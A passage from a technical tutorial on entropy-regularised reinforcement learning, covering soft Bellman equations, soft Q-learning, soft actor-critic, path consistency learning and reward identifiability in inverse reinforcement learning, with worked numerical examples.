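When every action leads to a known next state and γ is 1, the soft Bellman equations have a solution that doesn't mention intermediate values. Let z(s) = exp(V(s)/β). Substituting the equation for Q into the one for V gives

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) z(s′)

This is linear in z, like Todorov's equation for controlled transitions. One can replace z(s′) by its own sum, then do the same at the following state, and continue until the episode ends, where V is 0 and z is 1. The rewards along each path add up inside a single exponential, and the reference probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole path:

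V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(total future reward / β) ]

The tree has three paths. The reference takes A with probability 0.9, B then C with probability 0.09, and B then D with probability 0.01. The average is 0.9 × e⁵ + 0.09 × e⁰ + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 354, and the soft value is 0.587 as before.

For a language model, applying the path form at the start of a response is equivalent to treating the complete response as one action, so V of the prompt is β log Z(x). The response-level and token-level descriptions therefore have the same optimal policy. Partway through a response, V of the text so far is β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference model.

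The path form also gives a better bound on the gap for text. If the reference produces responses with a reward of at least R with total probability P, the average is at least P exp(R/β), so

V(s) ≥ R − β log(1/P)

The relevant probability is that of writing any excellent response, which may be far higher than that of writing a particular one. If one response in a million is excellent and β = 0.05, the soft value is within 0.7 points of an excellent response's reward, even if each individual response has a probability of e⁻²⁴⁰.

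In principle, one can estimate V(s) by sampling completions from the reference and averaging exp(reward/β), but rare, high-reward paths may supply most of that average. In the tree, the path through D supplies 62% of it, but 100 samples from the reference have a 37% chance of missing that path. If they miss it, the estimate would be around 0.49, and one could not tell from the samples that it was too low.

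### Why the path form fails under chance

Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that has a 1% chance of paying a reward of 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The soft Bellman equations take an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the ticket is worth 0.01. The path form at β = 0.1 gives a very different answer:

0.1 × log(0.99 × e⁰ + 0.01 × e¹⁰) ≈ 0.54

By this calculation, the ticket is better than a guaranteed reward of 0.5. If the reference policy gives both options equal probability, an agent using the path form buys the ticket about 60% of the time and gets a mean reward of 0.21. An agent using the correct Q-values buys it 0.7% of the time and gets a mean reward of 0.496.

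The path through D in the tree also had a reference probability of 1% and a reward of 1, but the path form gave the right value there. In the tree, the 1% comes from the reference policy's action probabilities, which the agent can override for a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. Subtracting that penalty from the reward of 1 leaves 0.54. The agent can't override the lottery draw, but the path form treats the draw as if the agent could override it by accepting a penalty.

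Levine gives a general account of this error. In his model, each step has a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward), and the agent infers its actions by conditioning on a "yes" at every step. The logarithms of the resulting probabilities are soft values. When transitions are deterministic, they satisfy the soft Bellman equations exactly. When transitions are random, the backup becomes, in Levine's units with β = 1,

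Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

Levine calls these Q-values optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if much worse ones are more likely, and he warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour. Conditioning on success also changes the apparent odds of events outside the agent's control. In the example, the ticket looks 99.6% likely to win given a good result. That figure is reasonable for buyers who did well, but it isn't the chance of winning for someone deciding whether to buy a ticket.

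He corrects this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change. The divergence between the agent's paths and the target distribution then reduces to rewards and policy entropy, as in the deterministic case, and solving backwards gives E[V(s′)] in place of log E[exp(V(s′))]. The agent now approximates the exact posterior over paths as closely as it can by changing only its own actions.

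By Jensen's inequality, the path form gives a value at least as high as the correct backup does for the same next-state values, and the size of the excess depends on β. When the next-state values differ little compared with β, the excess is roughly their variance divided by 2β. As β approaches zero, the path form approaches the value of the best possible next state, however unlikely that state is.

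The path form also fails under discounting, even if every transition is deterministic. When γ is below 1, the equation for z contains z(s′) raised to the power γ, so it is no longer linear. The discount acts like the warehouse robot's chance of breaking down, another event the agent can't control.

Neither problem arises in ordinary text generation, because the model chooses every token and γ is 1. The first does arise when a language model reads search results or program output, because the model doesn't choose that text. Averaging exponentiated rewards over whole transcripts would then give the model credit for lucky search results. Avoiding this requires an ordinary average over outside events at the step where they occur.

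### Two conventions for Q

Different papers write the soft Bellman equations in ways that look incompatible. The main difference is whether the log-probability of the reference belongs to Q. The equations here leave it out. The other convention adds it:

Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s)

Since π_ref exp(Q/β) equals exp(Q̃/β), the reference then disappears from the formulas for the value and the policy:

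V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q̃(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = exp((Q̃(s, a) − V(s))/β)

V is the same in both conventions. In the Bellman equation for Q̃, the reward becomes r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s). A KL-penalised problem is therefore identical to an entropy-bonus problem with this reward. Levine uses the same fact to justify assuming a uniform prior over actions, since any other prior can be included in the reward.

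At the root of the tree, Q is 0.5 for A and 0.770 for B, while Q̃ is 0.489 for A and 0.540 for B. Each convention's formula gives the root a value of 0.587. The conventions can rank actions differently, because Q ranks them by the value that follows and Q̃ ranks them by their probability under the optimal policy. In the earlier example with three answers, the good answer has the highest Q, at 2, but the fair answer has the highest Q̃, at −0.20 compared with −0.30 for the good answer, so the optimal policy gives the fair answer most often.

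Symbols also vary. *Soft Q(λ)* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) uses the same symbols as Schulman and colleagues, but other works use β for the inverse temperature or the discount.

| Work | Temperature | Discount | Form of the soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | τ | γ | Average weighted by the reference |
| Mahajan and Seymour | τ | γ | Average weighted by the reference |
| Fox and colleagues | 1/β | γ | Weighted average, with costs in place of rewards |
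| Haarnoja and colleagues | α | γ | Unweighted integral over actions |
| Levine | 1, or α | mostly omitted | Unweighted integral over actions |
| Kang | λ, set to 1 | β | Unweighted sum |

Dropping the reference policy while keeping the same reward changes the problem to the one with an entropy bonus, whose soft values can exceed the ordinary optimum. Kang shows that at a temperature of 1, the unweighted log-sum-exp of the Q-values in a single state is between the largest Q-value and that value plus log|A|. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the upper bound is 10.8 above the largest Q-value.

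That inequality doesn't hold for the reference-weighted average, which never exceeds the maximum, but Mahajan and Seymour state it directly after the weighted formula. If two actions both have a Q-value of 1, the weighted average is 1, while the unweighted form gives 1 + β log 2. The error doesn't affect the learning rules they derive, but a reader who relied on it would conclude that the soft value overstates the best achievable reward, when it understates it.

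The unweighted form also appears in economics. Economists who study sequences of choices, such as workers moving between jobs, often assume that people maximise perfectly but that each option's payoff includes a random shock the researcher can't see. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the expected value of the best option equals the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, and the choice probabilities are those of the entropy-regularised agent. A researcher therefore can't tell from observed choices, or from a soft value computed from them, whether an agent values randomness or always picks the best option under changing tastes.

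### A similar average that need not converge

The word "softmax" also refers to averaging Q-values using the Gibbs policy's probabilities. This Boltzmann-weighted average is the expected Q-value under that policy. From the relation between V and Q, it equals the soft value plus β times the KL divergence at that state. Someone who forgets to subtract the penalty at the next state when computing soft values therefore uses this average by mistake.

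The log-average and the Boltzmann-weighted average have the same limits, approaching the maximum at low temperature and the reference's mean at high temperature. But the contraction proof requires that the average never move by more than the largest change in any Q-value, and the Boltzmann-weighted average can violate this. For example, with two actions whose Q-values are 0 and 0.24, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the weighted average is 0.2200. If the first Q-value falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, the weighted average rises by 0.0120, more than either Q-value moved, because the better action gains probability as well as value. The log-average rises by only 0.0085. Unless γ is low enough to compensate, a backup with the weighted average can enlarge an error.

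Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in a very small problem with one state with two actions, a terminal state and γ = 0.98. For a range of temperatures, the Boltzmann-weighted average backup has two fixed points, so the result of repeating it depends on the initial guess. They also ran SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates each Q-value from the next action the agent actually takes. With Boltzmann action probabilities at a temperature of about 0.06, its estimates never settled, which they attribute to random updates pushing the estimates back and forth between the two fixed points.

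Their alternative is mellowmax, the log-average with uniform weights. They prove that its output never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values, and in the same example it converged quickly to a single fixed point. Mellowmax is the soft value for a uniform reference, and they note that it can be derived from a KL penalty.

They use it differently, however, because their agent's objective has no penalty. They want a policy whose expected Q-value equals the mellowmax, so they raise the temperature of the Boltzmann policy separately in each state until the two match. In the regularised problem, the temperature stays at β in every state, and the expected Q-value equals the mellowmax once the penalty is subtracted.

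The Boltzmann-weighted average can perform well despite lacking a convergence guarantee. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) used it instead of the maximum to compute training targets for deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network. This improved test scores, and the gain didn't depend on how the agent explored. The paper also gives a performance bound and shows that the operator reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. The contraction property guarantees that exact backups reach a unique answer, but a neural network trained on samples only approximates these backups, and errors in its estimates can matter more than the choice of operator.

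## Learning soft Q-values from experience

An exact soft Bellman backup requires the transition probabilities and a pass over every state and action. Soft Q-learning needs neither, because it updates its Q-values from one observed step at a time.

### The algorithm

Suppose first that the agent keeps its Q-values in a table. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It then computes V(s′), the soft value of s′, from the current table and adjusts a single entry:

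Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards its target, r + γV(s′). If the episode has ended, V(s′) is zero.

In the two-decision tree of the previous section, choosing B and then D earns a reward of 1. Suppose every Q-value starts at zero, β = 0.1, η = 0.5, and the agent takes that path twice. In the first episode, B's Q-value stays at zero because V(B) is still zero, and D's rises to 0.5. In the second, V(B) is 0.276, so B's Q-value rises to 0.138, and D's rises to 0.75. The reward's effect on Q-values moves back one decision per episode, so learning is slow when the reward comes hundreds of steps after the first decision.

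Each update needs only one sampled next state because the soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over next states. The lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.01 produces targets of 1 and 0 that average 0.01, its correct value. Fox and colleagues prove that the table converges to the exact soft Q-values with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

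With a neural network Q_θ in place of the table, Haarnoja and colleagues repeat four operations:

1. Sample an action from the Gibbs policy for the current Q-values, and store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of up to a million past steps.
2. Draw 64 stored transitions at random, and compute the target y = r + γV(s′) for each, using an older copy of the network for V(s′).
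3. Adjust the weights θ slightly to reduce ½(Q_θ(s, a) − y)², treating y as a constant.
4. At intervals, usually every 1,000 steps, overwrite the older copy with the current weights.

The target uses an older copy of the network because the same weights determine the Q-values at every state. Raising Q_θ(s, a) may also raise the Q-values at s′, which would raise the target and lead to another increase. Freezing the copy keeps the target fixed for a while. Haarnoja and colleagues found that updating the copy too often could destabilise training.

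The target doesn't depend on how the agent chose a, or on what it did after reaching s′. The algorithm is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn from data collected by other policies, including earlier versions of its own. It learns nothing directly about actions that don't appear in the data.

### Why a hard maximum overestimates

G-learning applies the same update to a table, but Fox and colleagues used the penalty only to learn the ordinary optimal policy faster.

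Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth −0.5, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both estimates are correct on average, but the larger of the two averages 0.75, while the better action is worth only 0.5. Economists call this upward bias the winner's curse, because the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

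Averaging the two estimates under a uniform reference gives 0, which is too low by 0.5. The soft value lies between this average and the maximum and falls smoothly as β rises, so some temperature must give the right answer on average. In this example, that temperature is about 0.39. Fox and colleagues use this argument to show that a bias-free schedule of temperatures exists, but an agent can't use it to find the schedule, because the right temperature depends on the unknown true values.

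Noise also biases the soft average upward. At β = 0.39 the true soft value of the two actions is about 0.26, so an average estimate of 0.5 overshoots it by 0.24, nearly as much as the hard maximum overshoots the hard value. In this example the penalty helps mainly by shifting the estimate down, which offsets the upward error. If the goal is to learn the regularised values themselves, the penalty helps much less, unless β is large compared with the noise.

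The error harms decisions most when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent still picks the right action, and if it is much smaller, the wrong choice loses little reward. Updates can also carry inflated values from one state to another, so that a clearly bad action looks good because it leads to states with overestimated values. Near-greedy exploration partly corrects this, since the agent visits overestimated states more often, which makes their estimates more accurate.

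Fox and colleagues lowered the temperature β during learning by increasing 1/β in proportion to the number of updates. They chose the rate using five short preliminary runs. In one of their noisy tasks, β fell to 0.04 after 250,000 updates.

The G-learning experiments used an 8 × 8 grid in which moves sometimes slid to a neighbouring square, and averaged results over 100 runs. When the penalty for each step was also noisy, G-learning had less bias, smaller value errors and a better policy than Q-learning and four other algorithms. Evaluating the uniform policy also beat Q-learning at first, because Q-learning had to undo its early mistakes, but Q-learning later overtook it. The grids were small and the runs used a tuned schedule, so the results are better evidence for the explanation of the bias than for how much G-learning would help on a large problem.

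### Continuous actions

A robot's joint can take any torque in a range, so the sum over actions becomes an integral that has no simple formula when Q is a neural network. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which draws actions from some convenient distribution q and corrects for how often q produces them:

V(s) = β log E_{a∼q}[ exp(Q(s, a)/β) / q(a) ]

This version uses entropy regularisation without a reference policy. With a KL penalty instead, the exponential is multiplied by π_ref(a|s). Each estimate used 50 sampled actions.

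A uniform q works badly with many joints. If good torques occupy a tenth of the range for each of eight joints, only one uniform sample in 100 million is good on all eight. The ideal q is the Gibbs policy, whose density is exp((Q − V)/β). The ratio inside the average then equals exp(V/β) for every action, so a single sample gives V exactly.

To act, the agent needs samples from the Gibbs policy, but a general Q-function provides no direct way to draw them. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore train a second network that takes the state and random noise and outputs an action. Their training method, Stein variational gradient descent, produces a batch of actions for one state and adjusts each action in two ways. It moves the action in the direction that increases Q, averaged over nearby actions, and it pushes nearby actions apart, more strongly as β grows. Together, these adjustments spread the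 batch over the regions where Q is high, in roughly the Gibbs proportions.

Without the push, the actions would all move to a peak of Q. The algorithm would then closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method of the time, which trains a network to output one high-value action per state. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that their algorithm is in effect an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) evaluates them.

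Computing q(a) for the sampling network requires the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, and this determinant is usually zero early in training. One suggested fix is to start with uniform samples and switch to the network's samples later.

Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2018, replaced this network with a simpler policy. For each state, the new policy network outputs a mean and a spread for every action dimension. The agent draws from the corresponding Gaussian and squashes the result into the permitted range. The probability density now has a formula, so the agent can estimate the soft value of a state by sampling an action and computing

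Q(s, a) − β log π(a|s)

The average of this quantity over the policy's actions is the policy's own soft value, which can be estimated without an integral or importance weights. Training then moves the Gaussian towards π*, the Gibbs policy for the current Q-values, by reducing KL(π ‖ π*). The method thus alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It also trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller estimate to counter the upward bias that Fox and colleagues described. A later version adjusts β automatically.

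A single Gaussian can't represent two separate good options. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, the Gibbs policy may favour both left and right, while a Gaussian must either favour one side or put much of its probability on hitting the obstacle. Soft actor-critic gives up this flexibility for a policy that is much easier to train. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers soft actor-critic among the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

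### The robot experiments

The 2017 experiments focused on tasks where keeping several options open should help. In the simplest, a point could move to any of four equally good goals. Haarnoja and colleagues' policy reached all four across different attempts, while DDPG learned to reach only one.

In a second task, a simulated swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction and a large bonus for crossing a finish line in the forward direction. An agent that settled early on swimming backwards would never find the bonus. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming forwards, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. In a third task, a four-legged robot had to reach a target through a maze with two passages that looked the same at first, but a barrier blocked one. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

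These results are evidence that a spread-out policy can avoid committing too early. They come from "several runs" of each algorithm, and five runs would be enough to produce both percentages. The tasks were also built to penalise early commitment, and the other method was a deterministic one from the same period, so the comparison is weak evidence of how soft Q-learning ranks against current algorithms.

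Haarnoja and colleagues also used soft Q-learning to pretrain the four-legged robot to move fast in any direction, then placed it in hallways and a U-shaped maze. On average over ten runs, it learned these tasks faster than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG. Pretraining with DDPG was a poor start because the robot had learned to run in one arbitrary direction.

### When rewarding randomness misleads

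In the hallway tasks, the team lowered β from 0.1 to 0.001 within the first 20 rounds of fine-tuning because the best policy there was nearly deterministic. If β stays too high, the agent may prefer a worse outcome that tolerates random actions to a better one that requires precise actions.

Suppose a precise manoeuvre takes ten steps, and only one of ten actions is safe at each step. Completing it gives a reward of 1. An easier route gives 0.5 and allows any action at every step. With a uniform reference policy, the precise route has a penalty of 10 × β log 10, or about 23β, and the easier route has none. When β is above about 0.022, the easier route scores higher on the regularised objective. More training won't change this, because the easier route is the correct solution to the regularised problem.

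The preference can be useful during learning. Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a grid beside a cliff, with an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning found the short path along the edge and kept falling off. G-learning stayed away from the edge early on, because staying safe there requires ruling out downward moves, which the penalty discourages it from doing. Far from the edge, random moves do no harm, so it doesn't need to rule any out.

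Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that maximum-entropy methods can fail on complex control tasks that require precise, low-entropy behaviour, even where algorithms without the entropy objective succeed. They attribute this to a trade-off in which entropy helps exploration and robustness but can steer optimisation away from the precise policy.

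More random actions don't always produce wider exploration. When Haarnoja and colleagues pre-trained the walking robot at temperatures β from 10 down to 0.01, it covered more ground at lower temperatures because its policy favoured moving fast. At the lowest temperature, it also moved in less varied directions.

### Enforcing the equations along whole paths

One-step updates pass information back slowly. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use many steps at once. When transitions are deterministic, combining the soft Bellman equations with the formula for the Gibbs policy gives

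V(s) = r(s, a) − β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + γV(s′)

This holds for every action, including bad ones. A bad action leads to a low reward or a low next value, but the optimal policy also gives it a low probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability exactly offsets the shortfall.

Applying the equation at successive states cancels the values in between. For any path of d steps,

V(s_0) = Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} γⁱ ( r_i − β log [π*(a_i|s_i) / π_ref(a_i|s_i)] ) + γᵈ V(s_d)

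In the tree, the root has a soft value of 0.587. Choosing B and then C gives no reward, but the equation still holds on that path. The optimal policy takes B 6.2 times as often as the reference, which contributes −0.183, and takes C about 2,200 times less often, which contributes 0.770, for a total of 0.587. The ordinary Bellman equation has no term comparing the policy with the reference. It gives the root a value of 1, which can't be inferred from the rewards on this path.

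Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy and a set of values are optimal for the regularised problem if they satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action. Their algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), therefore trains a policy network and a value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the path equation. PCL uses the entropy version, which leaves out π_ref. If a path does better than the current value and action probabilities imply, the update raises the value of its first state and makes its actions more likely. PCL can train on both new paths and old ones from a replay buffer.

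A variant called Unified PCL derives both the policy and the values from one Q-network. With one-step paths, it closely resembles soft Q-learning, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a one-step special case of PCL. The training rules differ in that soft Q-learning treats the next state's value as fixed during an update, while PCL adjusts the values at both ends of the path.

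That difference matters when outcomes are random. Suppose a lottery ticket leads to a state called "won" or "lost". Even with correct values, each path has an error, because each outcome differs from the average. PCL can reduce the squared errors by moving the values of "won" and "lost" closer together, which makes correct values wrong. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments, the squared error from sampled paths is a biased estimate of the true squared error.

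The experiments compared PCL with A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from fresh data, and with an improved form of deep Q-learning. The tasks were a random decision tree with 20 levels and a set of symbol-manipulation problems such as copying, reversing and adding numbers. PCL and A3C performed similarly on some easy tasks, but PCL did clearly better on the harder addition tasks, and it beat deep Q-learning on every task. Adding ten expert demonstrations to PCL's replay buffer improved its performance considerably. The plotted results are averages over five runs per task, or ten for the tree, using the best settings found for each method in an extensive search.

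A follow-up method, Trust-PCL, uses a relative-entropy (KL) penalty. According to the survey, this combines the stability of methods that limit each policy change with the ability to reuse old data.

### Soft Q-learning as a policy-gradient method

A policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected return. Schulman and colleagues derive its equivalence to a soft Q-learning step first for a single decision. Let Q_θ(a) be the estimated reward of action a, let v be the soft value of these estimates, and let π be their Gibbs policy. Rearranging the formula for the Gibbs policy gives

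Q_θ(a) = v + β log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Soft Q-learning reduces the average of ½(Q_θ(a) − r)², whose gradient is E[∇Q_θ(a) (Q_θ(a) − r)]. The expression above splits ∇Q_θ(a) into ∇v and β∇log π(a), so the loss gradient has two parts:

β E[ ∇log π(a) (v + β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − r) ] + ∇v E[ v + β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − r ]

Now suppose that the actions come from π itself. Three facts simplify the part with ∇log π:

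- The average of ∇log π(a) is zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so v drops out.
- The average of ∇log π(a) × r is the gradient of the expected reward.
- The average of ∇log π(a) × log [π(a)/π_ref(a)] is the gradient of the KL divergence.

Writing J for the regularised objective, E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), the result is

∇L = −β ∇J + (v − J) ∇v

A gradient-descent step on the Q-loss therefore increases J, the value the policy achieves, exactly as a policy-gradient step would. It also moves the estimated value v towards J. Actor-critic methods combine the same two updates.

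For example, suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, both estimated Q-values are 0, β = 1, and the reference is uniform. Descent on the Q-loss raises the first Q-value at a rate of 1/2 and leaves the second unchanged. The policy-gradient part raises the first by 1/4 and lowers the second by 1/4. The value part raises both by 1/4, because v is 0 and J is 1/2. The two parts sum to 1/2 for the first Q-value and 0 for the second, which matches the Q-loss update.

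Schulman and colleagues prove the same split for problems with many steps. Their result requires the Q-function to define the policy, with no separate policy network. It also requires the actions to come from the current Gibbs policy and the gradient to treat the distribution of sampled states and actions as fixed. The equality holds only on average, so individual updates may have different amounts of noise. The equivalent policy-gradient method weights the value error by 1/β relative to the policy term.

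The equivalence with policy gradients does not hold for old data. If the actions come from another policy, the average of ∇log π(a) is generally not zero, and the average of ∇log π(a) × r is no longer the gradient of the current policy's expected reward. One-step soft Q-learning can still learn from such data because its target remains valid, but its update is no longer a policy-gradient step.

Multi-step targets have a more serious problem, because they include rewards from later actions. In the tree, suppose the data come from the reference policy and the agent already knows the correct Q-values. A two-step target for B is the reward that follows minus the Gibbs policy's penalty of 0.230. The reference policy usually continues with C, so the target averages 0.1 − 0.230 = −0.130, although B's correct value is 0.770. The target would average 0.770 if the actions came from the Gibbs policy.

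### The Atari comparison

Schulman and colleagues tested the equivalence on Atari games. They took A2C, a synchronised version of A3C, and changed only its update rule, from the policy gradient to the Q-learning gradient. The learning curves, averaged over three runs, were almost identical in most games. The Q-learning version was also stable without a delayed copy of the network or a separate exploration schedule.

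They had to modify the loss to get this match. With β = 0.01, the squared Q-error implies a weight of 100 on the value error, while A2C normally uses 0.5. A weight of 100 made both methods unstable, so they rescaled the two parts of the gradient to A2C's usual proportions. The experiment supports the claim that the two kinds of update behave alike in practice, but it does so with the rescaled gradient rather than the gradient of the plain Q-loss.

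Another test changed one line of a standard deep Q-network, replacing the maximum in the target with a soft value. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.1, the soft version seemed to do slightly better than the original, but with a KL penalty it did worse. The two soft versions differ only by a constant, which gives an agent with an entropy bonus a reason to prolong the episode. Schulman and colleagues concluded that the apparent benefit might come from this constant rather than the softness. Each version had only two runs per game, so the small differences may not be reliable.

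They also compared two ways of using entropy in A2C. The common shortcut rewards randomness at the current step only, while the full objective also counts its effect on later steps. The full version performed as well as the shortcut, or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the shortcut.

### Several steps at a time from old data

Mahajan and Seymour (2026) address the bias in multi-step targets with Soft Q(λ). The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each target by the ratio of the later actions' probability under the Gibbs policy to their probability under the policy that collected the data. In the tree, this ratio is about 10 when the reference chooses D. Over a path with ten such choices it would be about 10 billion, so a few rare paths would dominate the estimate. Importance sampling also requires the probabilities that the data-collecting policy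 assigned to its actions, which may be unknown.

Soft Q(λ) uses a different correction, called a tree backup. At each later state, it keeps the current estimates for the actions that the agent didn't take and updates only the part of the value that comes from the action it did take. The target for a state and action is their current Q-value plus a sum of errors along the path:

δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − Q(s_k, a_k)

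Each later error is weighted by the discount and by the Gibbs probabilities of the actions leading to it. KL penalties don't appear separately because the soft value V already includes them. Once the agent has learned the correct values, a C observed after B has a weight of only 0.0004, so the reference policy's bad choices barely affect B.

The method can also speed up early learning. In the first episode through B and D, one-step soft Q-learning left B's target at zero. The tree backup adds D's error of 1 with a weight of 0.1, the probability the initial Gibbs policy gives D, so B's target rises to 0.1 in that same episode.

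The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, further discounts later errors. For each state and action, the algorithm keeps a record called an eligibility trace, which is multiplied at each step by γλ times the probability of the action taken. These traces let the algorithm apply each new error to earlier choices without waiting for the episode to end.

Weighting by probability also limits how far back new information can affect Q-values. If the Gibbs policy spreads its probability evenly over ten actions, each step reduces the weight tenfold, even when the data come from that policy. Soft Q(λ) may therefore gain little over one-step learning at high temperatures, where the policy is most random.

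Mahajan and Seymour say that their derivations allow stable learning from data collected by any policy, without a delayed copy of the network. They derive the method, Soft Q(λ), for tables of values and report no experiments. Nachum and colleagues had identified off-policy learning with neural networks as the main weakness of value-based methods, and Soft Q(λ) has not yet been tested in that setting.

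## Recovering a reward from a policy, and the language model as a Q-function

Soft Q-learning uses the soft Bellman equations to find the optimal policy for a given reward. One can also use the equations to find the rewards for which a given policy would be optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning does this with human behaviour, and DPO does it with language models.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

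Under the optimal policy, Q(s, a) − V(s) equals β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], and Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Eliminating Q gives

r(s, a) = β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can estimate its policy and the transition probabilities, but behaviour doesn't reveal the soft values. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as its soft value. They prove this for entropy regularisation, and it carries over to a KL penalty because a known reference policy only adds a known term to the reward.

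A policy does not determine a unique reward. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

In the two-decision tree, with β = 0.1, the optimal policy picks B at the root 62% of the time and then almost always picks D. All three sets of rewards in the table produce exactly this policy.

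| Action | Original reward | Reward if V is 0 everywhere | Reward if V(root) = 0 and V(B) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ends the episode) | 0.5 | −0.087 | −0.087 |
| B (leads to C or D) | 0 | 0.183 | −4.817 |
| C | 0 | −0.770 | 4.230 |
| D | 1 | 0.230 | 5.230 |

The totals for complete paths are all lower than the original totals by the same amount, even though the last column alone makes choosing B look like a serious mistake. A, B then C, and B then D originally earn 0.5, 0 and 1. In both of the other columns they earn −0.087, −0.587 and 0.413, which is 0.587 less each time. Behaviour in this tree therefore fixes the differences in total reward between whole paths, but not how the reward is divided among their steps.

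Moving reward between steps in this way is called potential-based shaping. It adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and co-authors showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of ordinary decision problems. Kang gives a short proof for the soft case. Shaping raises every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), which raises V(s) by the same amount, so Q − V, and therefore the policy, stays the same. Conversely, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment only if they differ by shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

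The ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to imitate the agent in the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose choosing B now ends the episode immediately. Under the original reward, the agent should pick A 99.9% of the time, because B earns nothing. An agent given the rewards in the middle column would still pick B 62% of the time, because its reward for B includes the value of a second choice that no longer exists.

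An observer learns even less about the reward from ordinary optimal behaviour. A deterministic policy shows which action is best but not by how much, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. A soft policy also shows how large the gaps between Q-values are, but only in units of β. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows β; otherwise, the scale of the reward would also be unknown.

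### What extra evidence narrows it down

Observing a second agent with the same reward can help recover that reward if the agent has a different discount factor or acts in a different environment. In the tree, an agent that ignores future rewards would almost always pick A, which would show that the first agent values B for the rewards that follow it.

Cao and colleagues require that inverting the Bellman equation for each agent give the same reward, which yields one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknown values per state. If the two problems differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping in one environment changes it in exactly the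 same way as some shaping in the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and to two experts who differ only in their discount factors. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the equations have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward if the two agents' problems are nearly alike.

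Economists usually assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is a well-known model of bus maintenance that includes the cost of replacing an engine in its specification. In the tree, suppose an observer knows that A earns 0.5 and C earns 0. The policy makes A less likely than the reference does, which contributes −0.087 to A's reward, so V(root) must be 0.587. The same calculation for C gives V(B) = 0.770, and the observer can then calculate the rewards of B and D from these values.

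A third approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and tries to split the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions:

- The reward depends only on the current state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
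- Training reaches an exact equilibrium.
- The states are sufficiently connected. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and chains of such links must join all the states together.

Text doesn't meet the last condition. Each partial text has only one predecessor, so the links join only texts that differ in their final token. A related result of Cao and colleagues doesn't apply to text either. They show that the reward can be recovered when the agent has a fixed deadline, because its behaviour changes as the deadline approaches while the reward stays the same. Their theorem requires a single time at which the agent could be in any state, but a text of ten tokens and one of twenty can't occur at the same step.

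### The soft policy as a model of imperfect choice

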